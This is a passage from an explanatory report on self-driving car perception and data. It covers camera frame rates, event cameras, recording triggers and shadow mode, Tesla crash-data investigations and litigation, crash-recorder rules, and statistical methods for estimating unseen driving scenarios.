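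A clock that is wrong is harder to deal with, because the timestamps match even when the readings were taken at different times. The resulting error grows with speed, so a check in a parked car against fixed targets would miss it. Engineers can detect it by comparing the positions two sensors report for many moving objects.

### The slowest safe rate

The frame rate that perception needs depends on how much room the car has to stop. Braking at 6 m/s² as before, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 75 m to stop. If an obstacle becomes visible at 100 m, the system has 0.83 s to react. With five frames for confirmation and 0.1 s of processing, it needs about 7 frames a second. It needs 12.5 if the obstacle becomes visible at 90 m and 75 at 80 m, and below 78 m no frame rate is high enough.

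*Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) presents a model, built at NVIDIA and Harvard, that makes a more detailed calculation for each road user near the car. The model starts with a processing delay of, say, one second and shortens it until the car could confirm the other road user and brake hard within 90 per cent of the available gap, ending up slower than that road user. The shortest delay among the road users in a camera's view sets that camera's minimum rate.

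Tests of the model on NVIDIA's driving software covered nine simulated scenarios, each run at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames a second. The lowest rate that avoided a crash ranged from less than 1 to 6 frames a second, depending on the scenario. In the most demanding one, a car travelling at 40 mph had traffic on both sides when the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary obstacle. The model's estimates always exceeded the true minimum. At the busiest moment, the three cameras under study together needed 32 frames a second, or 36 per cent of the 90 that the system normally processed.

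This is good evidence that 30 frames a second from every camera is more than ordinary traffic requires, but it applies much less to unanticipated situations. The model includes only road users that perception has already detected, and Hsiao and colleagues leave hidden and undetected objects to future work. In one scenario it allowed the side cameras one second per frame because nothing was beside the car. If a loose horse then ran in from the side at 10 m/s, it could cover 10 m before it appeared in an image. A system that lowers its frame rates where the road looks empty therefore needs a minimum rate that does not depend on what it has detected.

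### Cameras without frames

Each pixel in an event camera works independently, without frames, and sends a signal, called an event, whenever the brightness it measures changes by more than a set proportion. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* gives a time resolution of 1 to 10 microseconds for these cameras and a dynamic range of up to 120 to 140 decibels, compared with about 60 for conventional cameras. However, the sensor does not measure absolute brightness, so something that stays still in the view produces hardly any events.

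In the image from a camera mounted 1.4 m above the road on a car travelling at 30 m/s, debris 100 m ahead moves down at only about 8 pixels a second (again with 32 pixels per degree). A pedestrian running across the road at 12 km/h, 20 m ahead, moves at about 300 pixels a second. Event cameras are therefore much better suited to detecting sudden movement nearby than small obstacles far away.

Gehrig and Scaramuzza combined an event camera with an ordinary camera that takes 20 frames a second. One network processes each image and passes its output to a second network, which updates only the parts affected by each new event. In their tests, an image-only detector lost 10.8 points of average precision when its results were 50 ms old, or 6.4 points if software extrapolated each object's motion, while the combined system lost no accuracy. The combined system had the same 0.2 ms sensing delay as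 a camera taking 5,000 frames a second, but produced only 4 per cent more data than one taking 45 frames a second.

The 0.2 ms figure does not include computing time. The method needs about 10,000 times fewer operations than the dense methods it was compared with, but ran only 3.7 times faster. The accuracy tests between frames also left out objects that appeared or disappeared during the interval, which would include a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Examples in the paper show events revealing road users before the next image does, but they do not show how often this happens.

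Later work has concentrated on computing time. Many detectors collect events over a fixed period before processing them. *CETUS* (2025) reports that this adds more than 50 ms of delay, and its method processes events as they arrive instead. *Bend the Clock* (Sen, Cottereau and colleagues, 2026) scored detectors against the scene at the moment their output became available. On driving data, boxes that fitted the earlier scene perfectly would score only 73 out of 100 after a delay of 33 ms. One standard detector lost 4.2 points overall, but 10.1 for the fastest third of objects. Training it to predict 33 ms ahead recovered about 71 per cent of the overall loss. Prediction cannot work for an object that enters the view during the delay.

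Making decisions more often also leaves less new data for each one. At 180 decisions a second, a detector has at most 5.6 ms of new events per decision, and the earlier FlexEvent detector scored 13.1 points lower than at 20 decisions a second. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-Event Object Detection Across Operating Frequencies via Reliability-Supervised Routing and Asymmetric-Resolution Fusion*, reduced the loss to 3.1 points with a network that selects, for each part of the scene, whether to rely on the events or the latest image. *Event-Frame Fusion for Inter-Frame Segmentation via Event-Guided Motion* (2026) reports up to 500 updates a second for a related task, or 200 on an ordinary graphics processor. All these figures measure accuracy or speed on recordings, not how many crashes a car would avoid.

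### The cost of raising every rate

Doubling a camera's frame rate doubles the data it sends. It also doubles the computation and the heat, unless the neural network is made smaller. An 8-megapixel camera with 12 bits per pixel produces 2.9 gigabits per second at 30 frames per second and 5.8 at 60. Hsiao and colleagues estimated in 2022 that accurate perception with 12 cameras could exceed the computing capacity of a leading automotive chip. Chips have improved since, but newer models such as Alpamayo also need more computation.

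With a fixed amount of computing power, a higher frame rate leaves less computation for each image. A computer that can process 8-megapixel images 10 times a second could instead process 2-megapixel images 40 times a second. The debris at 100 m would then fill fewer than 2 rows of pixels instead of nearly 4, and the extra frames would mostly repeat the same unclear image. The faster setting would probably be better for detecting a cyclist 10 m away.

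Darkness also limits the frame rate. An exposure can last up to 33 ms at 30 frames a second but only 8.3 ms at 120, which collects a quarter of the light. Software can recover most of the lost light by adding frames together, but this brings back the blur and delay that the higher rate was meant to avoid. The benefit of adding more frames also shrinks as the rate rises. Gehrig and Scaramuzza calculated that accuracy falls by 6.9 points by the end of a frame interval at 30 frames a second, but by only 0.7 at 120.

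### What a slow log hides

A company can save money more easily by logging and labelling less often than by slowing down the live system. Less frequent labels do little harm when motion is smooth. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² and software interpolates its position between labels half a second apart, the error is at most 19 cm. *UniScene* (2024) used 2 Hz labels interpolated to 12 Hz because the original labels were too sparse for its purpose. But interpolation cannot add an object that appeared and vanished between two labels.

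Tests often use the labelling rate too. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) ran a later version of Alpamayo on every fifth frame of 10 Hz recordings, to match labels at 2 Hz. A bad decision that lasts 0.3 s can fall between two of those frames and not affect the score.

The greater danger is that engineers repair the wrong part. Suppose a camera runs at 20 Hz, alternating between long and short exposures, and a dark horse on an unlit road is visible only in the long ones. The detector finds the horse in every second frame. The tracker needs five detections in a row to confirm an object, so it never confirms the horse, and the car hits it.

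If the car logs every tenth frame, the saved frames are either all long exposures or all short ones. If they are all long, the detector found the horse in every saved frame, and an engineer would reasonably suspect the planner. If they are all short, the horse isn't visible in any of them, and the engineer might conclude that the car needs lidar. In both cases the live system had 10 good images a second, and a different confirmation rule could have prevented the crash.

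Logging the software's output at the full rate would expose this fault and take little storage. A list of 100 objects at 50 bytes each, saved 20 times a second, takes up 0.1 megabytes a second, while a single uncompressed image from the 8-megapixel camera takes up 12 megabytes. But the list contains only what the software found. To learn why the software missed something, engineers need every original image the sensor took in those few seconds.

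## Which sensor data is kept and which is lost

A car cannot keep every original image for long. Eight cameras with 5 megapixels each, at 12 bits per pixel and 36 frames a second, produce

8 × 5,000,000 × 12 × 36 ≈ 17.3 billion bits per second

Uncompressed sensor data comes to about 2.2 gigabytes (GB) a second, or 7.8 terabytes (TB) an hour, which fills a 1 TB drive in less than eight minutes. Flash memory also wears out as data is written to it. A drive rated for 600 TB of writes would reach its limit after 77 hours of driving. In 2021, Tesla recalled about 135,000 cars because years of much lighter use had worn out the flash memory in their touchscreen computers. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need 36 days to send the data from one hour of driving.

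Companies that own their test cars can fit large drives and unload the data at a depot, but they still run out of storage. BMW said in 2019 that its test fleet delivered about 1,500 TB a day to a data centre with space for 230,000 TB, which would fill up in five months if nobody deleted anything. Mobileye said in 2022 that it had collected about 200,000 TB in 16 million one-minute clips. This is 12.5 GB per minute, roughly a tenth of the uncompressed output of the eight cameras described above.

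Customers' cars have smaller drives and depend on the owner's Wi-Fi or a mobile connection that the company pays for to upload data. Tesla claims to have collected over 8 billion miles of FSD driving data, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation data* (2026). At an average of 30 mph, that is about 267 million hours of driving. If every car had the eight cameras above, the raw video would total 2 billion TB and would fill a million 20 TB drives even after 100-fold compression. Tesla almost certainly has only short clips and small logs from most of those miles, and no video from many of them.

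### From the buffer to the archive

New readings first go into a buffer, a fixed block of memory in which each new frame overwrites the oldest. The buffer holds ten seconds of raw video from the eight cameras, which takes up 21.6 GB. Unless something interrupts the overwriting, each image is lost ten seconds after the camera took it.

A recording trigger is a rule that copies the buffer to permanent storage when some condition holds, for example when the car brakes harder than 5 m/s². The trigger has to fire while the relevant seconds are still in the buffer. Suppose a car drives over a plank with a nail in it, and the tyre-pressure warning comes on a minute later. A trigger tied to the warning saves ten seconds of clear road, because the images of the plank are no longer in the buffer.

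The car then compresses the clip. Common video formats divide each image into blocks, describe each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and round the weakest patterns to zero. The debris at 100 m is so small and faint that this rounding can remove it. An engineer who opens the clip would then see a bare road and may wrongly conclude that the camera never registered the debris.

After compression by a factor of 100, a ten-second clip takes up 216 megabytes and uploads in about a minute and a half. If each of a million cars uploads one such clip a day, the total is 216 TB a day, so a company has good reason to cap the number of clips it accepts for each trigger. If the cap for an "animal on the road" trigger is 10,000 clips, clips of dogs may fill it in the first week, and a clip of a horse recorded in the third week would then not be uploaded.

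Finally, the car deletes its copy to make room, sometimes before the upload has succeeded. The company also has to decide how long to keep the clip on its servers and how to index it. A stored clip is useless if engineers cannot find it when they need it.

### Triggers and shadow mode

In shadow mode, driving software runs without controlling the car, and a program compares the software's output with what the driver or the active software did. If the driver brakes hard while the shadow software would have driven on, the car saves a clip. The method doesn't require a crash and can test new software on millions of miles before that software controls a car.

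Most disagreements between the driver and the shadow software have nothing to do with perception. Suppose drivers brake unexpectedly once every 100 miles because they have missed a turning or changed their minds, and once every 100,000 miles because of a hazard that the software overlooked. Then only about one clip in 1,000 shows a perception failure. Shadow mode also can't show whether the software would have noticed the hazard half a second later and stopped in time, because every image after the driver brakes comes from a car that is already slowing down.

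In June 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave the best-known public account of triggers when he explained at a computer-vision conference how the company had prepared to remove radar. Its engineers had written 221 triggers, including ones that fired when the radar and cameras disagreed, a detection flickered from frame to frame, the driver braked sharply, or the car entered a tunnel. Tesla went through seven rounds of running the software in shadow mode, collecting its failures and retraining it. The resulting training set had a million ten-second clips and took up about 1,500 TB. That is about 2,800 hours of driving, equivalent to ten seconds from each car in a fleet of a million. Once radar was removed, disagreement between radar and cameras could no longer be used to trigger data collection.

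By 2025 and 2026, FSD was doing much of the driving in these cars, so a driver's decision to take over had also become a useful trigger. It has the same weakness as sharp braking, since drivers also take over when the car is too slow or picks the wrong lane. End-to-end models also change what a program can compare. Two networks may plan matching paths even though one failed to detect a pedestrian on the pavement, and comparing only the paths would not reveal this. In October 2025, Karpathy's successor, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Tesla's fleet could supply about 500 years of driving a day, and that the company used triggers to extract the unusual part.

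A driverless fleet can't compare the system's decisions with a human driver's, so its triggers for saving data have to rely on other signs of trouble, such as hard braking, contact with an object, a request for remote assistance or a passenger complaint.

Outsiders cannot check which triggers Tesla uses today. In a submission to the low-visibility investigation, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep confidential how its vehicles transmit data and which data points they capture.

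### Hazards that leave no record

A trigger saves data only for events that its author anticipated or that disturbed the car or driver, so a hazard that passes unnoticed leaves no record. If a car drives past a strip of tyre in the next lane and neither the driver nor any software reacts, no braking or disagreement triggers a recording, and the buffer overwrites the images seconds later. Developers lose the chance to learn from a perception failure that hurt nobody, and the next car may hit the strip.

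The missing clips also distort the archive. Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 pieces of debris, with these invented chances of saving a clip:

| What happened | Encounters | Chance that the car saves a clip | Clips in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The car hit the debris** | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| **The car braked hard or swerved** | 150 | 90% | 135 |
| **The car drove past without reacting** | 800 | 1% | 8 |

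Collisions make up 5 per cent of the encounters but 24 per cent of the 188 clips. When a network is trained on the archive, most of its examples of debris come from emergencies, and very few show a car simply driving on.

Engineers who know the chances can correct the counts by dividing each one by its chance. The 8 clips then stand for about 800 encounters, with an error of about 280 either way because so small a count varies randomly. If the chance in the last row were zero, there would be no clips and the count couldn't be corrected. Engineers also can't correct the count for a hazard that nobody anticipated, because they don't know its chance.

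### Random samples, novelty scores and full logs

Random sampling gives every moment a known chance of being saved, however ordinary it looks. Suppose each car keeps one ten-second clip in 10,000. A car driven for an hour a day then saves about one clip every four weeks, and a million such cars save 36,000 clips a day. If the software misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of all clips, engineers who check a day's sample will find about 360 misses, including those that no trigger would have caught.

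Random sampling is almost useless for capturing rare hazards. If the million cars drive 30 million miles a day, an event that occurs once per 10 million miles happens three times a day. If the fleet keeps one clip in 10,000 at random, it saves an example about once every nine years.

Another method is to score each clip by how much it differs from earlier ones and save those with the highest scores. If the car keeps the top 1 per cent, and half of all rare hazards land there, it saves 50 times as many hazards as random sampling would with the same storage. The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* starts recordings on a similar principle. But this method also saves scenes that are novel but harmless, such as a carnival float, and these take up storage too. A more serious problem is that the score usually depends on how a neural network represents the scene. If the network represents a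 strip of tyre in the same way as bare road, the clip gets a low score and the car does not save it.

A company can also log everything on a few cars. One car with the eight cameras produces 62 TB in an eight-hour day, or about 6 TB after tenfold compression. The compressed data fits on a drive that staff can swap at the depot. A hundred such cars, each driving 200 km a day, cover about 4.5 million miles a year, so they would encounter the once-per-10-million-mile event about once every two years.

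Full logs are more useful for testing the triggers. Engineers can search the logs for 200 examples of a more common kind of hazard, then run the triggers on them. If the triggers fire in 60 cases, they catch about 30 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. Engineers still have to find the examples without using those triggers, and the result may not apply to other hazards.

### From miles to usable examples

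The losses at each step multiply:

usable examples = miles × event rate × chance registered × chance triggered × chance kept and found

Each chance applies only to the events that got through the previous step. If a fleet drives 100 million miles and an event occurs once per 10 million miles, the cars encounter it 10 times on average. If the sensors register 90 per cent of these events, 9 remain. If a trigger fires for 30 per cent of those, 2.7 remain. If engineers keep and find half of those, the fleet ends up with 1.35 examples, and there is a 26 per cent chance that it has none.

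If software recognises a fraction *k*/(*k* + 50) after *k* examples, as assumed earlier, it would recognise less than 3 per cent after 1.35 examples, compared with 17 per cent if all 10 encounters had been usable. Collecting 50 examples would take 3.7 billion miles of driving. Tesla's fleet covers that distance in about 18 days at its stated rate, while the hypothetical 5,000-car fleet from the sensor comparison would need 12 years.

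With these numbers, better triggers would raise the yield more than better sensors. Raising the chance of a trigger from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the yield, as would a second fleet of the same size, while perfect sensors would add only 11 per cent. The sensor would be the weakest step for the loose horse on an unlit road, which cameras registered in only 20 per cent of cases.

The formula can mislead engineers who assume the average trigger rate applies to every event. If equal numbers of events startled the driver and passed unnoticed, a rate of 0.3 might mean that triggers fire for 60 per cent of the startling events and none of the unnoticed ones. Driving more miles would then produce more examples of only the startling events.

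The probabilities in this example are invented, and companies do not seem to publish their own. But documents from investigations and lawsuits give some idea of the last step, in which engineers have to keep a recording and find it again.

### Records that are hard to find

When NHTSA upgraded its low-visibility investigation in March 2026, it wrote that Tesla had described internal "data and labeling limitations" that prevented the company from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. In a July follow-up, the agency asked how many examples Tesla had used to train and test two versions of its visibility check, how many of them showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and when the company had added to the collection. It also asked for ten randomly chosen examples of each condition. These figures would show how much rare data is ultimately used for training and testing in at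 least one company.

Tesla has also reported crashes late. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), after numerous Tesla reports arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. From NHTSA's first contacts with Tesla, the delays appeared to come from a data collection problem, which Tesla said it had fixed.

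A separate investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked for the vehicle logs, crash-recorder files and video behind each complaint or report, and for a description of how Tesla had searched for them. It also asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that Tesla's keyword search had returned many items unrelated to traffic violations. In January 2026, Tesla staff still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla expected to process about 10 incidents a week after that, so the 80 complaints and reports that NHTSA already had could take up to eight weeks. In February, Tesla told NHTSA that it had to complete the list of incidents before it could query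 for the associated data and then convert the files into a readable format. In March, citing the volume of data, it asked for six more weeks to deal with documents about its tests and software changes. Later that month, NHTSA agreed to accept a written account of any crash for which the agreed data was not available.

Electrek's article argues that a company with so much driving data should not need months to retrieve video of known incidents. This is a fair criticism of the last step, but retrieving video caused only part of the delay. Staff were also sorting complaints and legal files, and Tesla was answering three investigations at once. The memos don't show how Tesla's engineers search clips for training, and that search may work much better.

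Data from the most severe crashes is among the easiest to lose. Senators Markey and Blumenthal point out in their letter to NHTSA that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. According to Markey's office, Tesla's automated system then receives no data, and this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

A crash that the company recorded can also go uncounted, depending on the definition used. Tesla's safety statistics count a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA uses 15 seconds in its low-visibility investigation and 30 seconds in its Standing General Order. If a driver sees a lorry that FSD has missed, takes over, and hits it eight seconds later, the crash meets both of NHTSA's definitions but is left out of Tesla's statistics. Reports under the order don't include near misses, although the senators cite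 former Tesla data labellers who described watching clips of cars that nearly struck children.

### The crash file in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he reached for a dropped phone. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and the two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In the lawsuit that followed, the parties argued for months about whether Tesla had the car's data.

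According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's computer normally responds to such a crash by collecting the relevant data in a single file, called a snapshot, compressing it and sending it to Tesla. Tesla's system lists the file under the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks the contents, spreads them over several servers and indexes them by trip. Tesla can use this data to produce a video that shows what the car's systems detected and commanded.

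After the plaintiffs requested the data in May 2023, Tesla searched both indexes. It found the video from the forward-facing cameras and a diagnostic log, but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the complete snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that the car uploaded it within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. The sensors, the trigger and the upload had all worked, but Tesla had stored the file for more than five years without finding it.

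The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file, trying to destroy it and misleading the police. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that the company had wilfully withheld data or tried to destroy it. But she found a "negligent failure to timely locate and produce evidence" and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs. Electrek's account of years of deception therefore goes further than that order.

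Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for wilful violations in October 2025. This seems to confuse two cases, because the October order Electrek reported at the time came from a different judge, Michael Robinson, in a separate wrongful-death lawsuit.

The recovered data matters for perception because no one can tell from a crash alone which step failed. The plaintiffs argued that the log would prove the car's radar had detected the parked Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 m) away. A car at 62 mph (100 km/h) needs about 78 m to stop, as in the mattress example. If the plaintiffs are right, the radar detected the Tahoe in time, and better sensors would not have solved the problem. The software may have discarded the radar return as background.

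In August 2025, the jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault and ordered it to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November the company was still asking the appeals court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash.

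After a serious crash, the insurer often writes the car off and disposes of it, so the owner can lose the copy of the data stored in the car without noticing. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to tell the insurer to hold the car until they know what happened.

### What the law makes a car record

Most rules on crash data cover the car's own motion, or whether a person or the system was driving. In late 2026, the main ones are these:

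| Rule | Where it applies | What the car must record |
|---|---|---|
| **US federal rule, Part 563** | Cars whose makers fit an event data recorder | Speed, pedals, seat belts and airbags, with speed for 5 seconds before a crash |
| **California Vehicle Code, section 38750** | Self-driving cars approved for public use | Sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision in autonomous mode |
| **UN Regulation 160, which the EU applies** | All new cars in the EU since July 2024 | Data similar to the US recorder's, without the owner's identity |
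| **UN Regulation 157** | Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane | Times at which the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or made an emergency manoeuvre |
| **Chinese standard GB 44497-2024** | New models with automated driving since January 2026 | Changes of control, and a stretch of data around a collision |

An event data recorder would have shown how fast McGee was driving and which pedal he was pressing, but not whether the car had detected the Tahoe. The US rule requires only two speed readings a second, so a car at 62 mph travels 14 m between readings. In December 2024, NHTSA raised the requirement to ten readings a second over 20 seconds, but it still didn't require images. Most makers must comply by September 2027.

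The triggers on these recorders can also miss collisions with pedestrians. Under the US and UN rules, a change in speed of 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds triggers recording, but an 1,800 kg car that hits an 80 kg person at 40 km/h slows by only about 1.7 km/h. The UN rule adds a trigger for cars with a bonnet that lifts to protect pedestrians, but other cars may record nothing when they hit a person.

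California's law is the most useful of these for perception because it requires companies to preserve sensor data for three years after a collision. If a driverless car narrowly misses a pedestrian, however, the law does not require the company to save anything. The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes, but not those they never learned of.

### Privacy and deletion dates

A car's cameras film the faces, number plates and front gardens of people who never agreed to it, and the footage can be misused. In April 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars in internal chats. European data-protection law allows a company to keep personal data only for a stated purpose and no longer than that purpose requires. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies that cannot get consent to make faces and plates unrecognisable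 before such video leaves the car.

Blurring a number plate has very little effect on perception, but blurring a face can hide where a pedestrian is looking, which helps to predict whether the person will step into the road. Companies can reduce this loss by extracting such details in the car before blurring the image, although this works only for details they already know are important.

Deletion deadlines can also erase footage of a hazard before anyone recognises it. German law requires records of whether the person or the system was driving to be erased after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. If a company applied a six-month limit to its video, and engineers recognised a new kind of hazard two years after it first appeared on the roads, three-quarters of the clips showing it would be gone, assuming that the cars had met it at a steady rate. A company can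 justify keeping crash recordings for years, but it has a much weaker case for keeping an apparently uneventful clip, because nobody can yet say what it would be used for.

Removing identifying details can also make an investigation harder. For each incident in the traffic-violation case, NHTSA asked Tesla for the owner's name and address, the vehicle identification number and the exact location. An investigator needs these details to match a complaint to a recording, but the European rule keeps them out of the crash recorder.

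One compromise is to delete the video but keep a numerical summary of each clip. A list of 1,000 numbers at two bytes each takes 2 kilobytes, about 100,000 times less than the compressed clip. When engineers discover a new hazard, they can search the summaries for similar scenes and estimate how often the fleet has met it. But they can't look for an object the network overlooked, because the summary contains only what the network extracted. If the company also keeps the time and place of each clip, the records may still reveal where an owner has been.

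## Estimating how much has not yet been seen

Saved recordings can help engineers estimate what is missing from them. ISO 21448 calls for such an estimate and, as Birkemeyer and colleagues report, suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. One useful quantity is the missing mass, the probability that the next situation is of a type nobody has seen yet.

### When nothing has happened yet

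Suppose an event has the same small probability *p* in every mile, and the miles are independent. The chance of driving *n* miles without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which it reaches 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

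*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if engineers check 30,000 randomly chosen clips and find no missed pedestrian, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share of clips with a miss is below 3 in 30,000, or one in 10,000. This means that if the true share were higher, they would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding no misses, not that the system has a 95 per cent probability of being safe.

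The best-known use of the rule is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so the distance is 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^−8, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

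Kalra and Paddock call this distance a theoretical lower bound because it assumes no fatal crashes, and real cars will have some. If one fatality occurs, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. Measuring a fatality rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 fatalities, or 8.8 billion miles at the fatality rate of human drivers.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND used a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which comes from the zero-event calculation above. It hardly affects the 8.8 billion miles either, because for 96 fatalities the Gaussian method gives a range of 77 to 115 and an exact calculation gives 78 to 117.

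Kalra and Paddock's assumption about fleet size is more open to criticism. In a December 2025 mailing-list exchange, Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the resulting figure of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock had instead asked what a company can prove before its cars are approved for mass use.

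Fleets have since grown, but even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash in the 220 million driverless miles that Electrek reports, the rule would only put their rate below 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is above the human figure. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to put the injury rate below the human one.

The rule can also bound the missing mass. Engineers freeze their list of types and then sort the next 30,000 situations. If all of them fit the list, the total probability of everything outside it is below one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, however many types that includes. The engineers must choose the number 30,000 in advance, because if they keep driving until a run of that length fits the list, one will eventually occur by chance.

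### Types that have appeared only once

A large collection usually contains a few types that have appeared just once, and their number shows how much is still missing. Suppose an engineer removes one of *n* recordings at random and checks whether its type still appears among the others. It doesn't if that type had appeared exactly once. If *f*₁ types had appeared exactly once, the chance of this is *f*₁/*n*. The removed recording stands in for the next situation on the road, so

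missing mass ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Comparing the expected values confirms this. A type with probability *p*ᵢ is absent from *n* independent samples with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*, so the expected missing mass is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n* over all types. It appears exactly once with probability *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1), so the expected value of *f*₁/*n* is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1). The corresponding terms differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*ᵢ, which is practically 1 for a rare type. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea, so statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.

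If 12 types have appeared exactly once in 50,000 situations, the missing mass is about 12/50,000 = 0.00024, or one new type in about 4,200 situations. This estimate is rough because it depends on so few types. If another 6 types have appeared twice, the estimate's standard error is about √(12 + 2 × 6)/50,000, or 0.0001, so the true value could easily be anywhere from one in 20,000 to one in 2,300.

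The fleet of 1,000 cars in the earlier coverage example meets 2 million situations a day. At an estimated share of 0.00024, about 480 of these belong to types that nobody has listed. Most may be harmless, since the estimate doesn't separate harmless types, such as a carnival float, from dangerous ones, such as a loose horse.

The missing mass also limits what engineers can claim about perception coverage. If the system correctly perceives 99.99 per cent of situations of known types, and the missing mass is 0.00024, overall coverage lies between 99.966 and 99.99 per cent, depending on how well the system generalises to unseen types. In the worst case, the system's overall failure rate is 3.4 times its failure rate on known types.

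### How many types are missing

The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability of meeting a new type, not the number of types still missing. Anne Chao's estimator, published in 1984, gives a minimum for that number. If *f*₂ types have appeared exactly twice, then at least about

*f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

types have not appeared at all. With 12 types seen once and 6 seen twice, this is 12²/(2 × 6) = 12.

The formula follows from assuming that all rare types are equally common and that each appears λ times on average in a collection of this size. If *f*₀ types never appear, then *f*₁ = λ*f*₀ types appear once and *f*₂ = λ²*f*₀/2 appear twice. Eliminating λ gives *f*₀ = *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). If some types are rarer than others, more types are missing than this estimate, so the formula gives only a minimum.

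The same missing mass can come from very different numbers of missing types. Twelve types with a probability of one in 50,000 each add up to a missing mass of 0.00024, and so do 12,000 types with a probability of one in 50 million each. Developers could find and fix the 12 types fairly quickly, but new ones among the 12,000 would keep appearing for decades.

Together, the counts can distinguish Koopman's two heavy-tail cases, in which two fleets have the same failure rate but face different numbers of kinds of surprise. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the first 1,000 surprises would be of kinds seen only once, while with 100 kinds hardly any would be. Engineers can therefore learn more from how often surprises repeat than from the failure rate alone.

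### The coupon collector

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses the coupon collector's problem, which also appeared in the discussion of highway categories. The problem is to find how many random draws a collector needs to get every type of coupon at least once.

Hauer and colleagues start with how often each known type occurs in recorded driving. They then add one hypothetical type with a chosen probability and scale down the probabilities of the others to make room. A computer draws random samples until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to find how many samples are enough in 95 per cent of the runs. If the real collection is larger than that and contains no new type, they consider the list complete for the chosen probability.

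They tried this on four distributions. Three were invented, and the fourth, which has six types of city driving, is based on data from the U.S. Department of Transportation. The table shows the number of samples needed for 95 per cent confidence.

| Known types | Hypothetical type with probability 0.001 | Hypothetical type with probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| **15, highway, invented** | 2,991 | 29,966 |
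| **45, highway, invented** | 3,001 | 30,312 |
| **6, city, based on real data** | 3,063 | 29,988 |
| **30, city, invented** | 46,007 | 47,876 |

The first three rows reproduce the rule of three, since 3/0.001 is 3,000 and 3/0.0001 is 30,000. The number of known types hardly affects the result because the hypothetical type is much rarer than any of them, so the computer has almost certainly drawn all the known types by the time it draws the hypothetical one.

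In the last row, 15 of the known types have probabilities of only 0.0001 to 0.0005. After 46,000 samples, a type with a probability of 0.0001 has a 1 per cent chance of still being unseen. If there are five such types, the chance that at least one is unseen is about 5 per cent. Most of the extra samples are therefore needed to find rare types already on the list.

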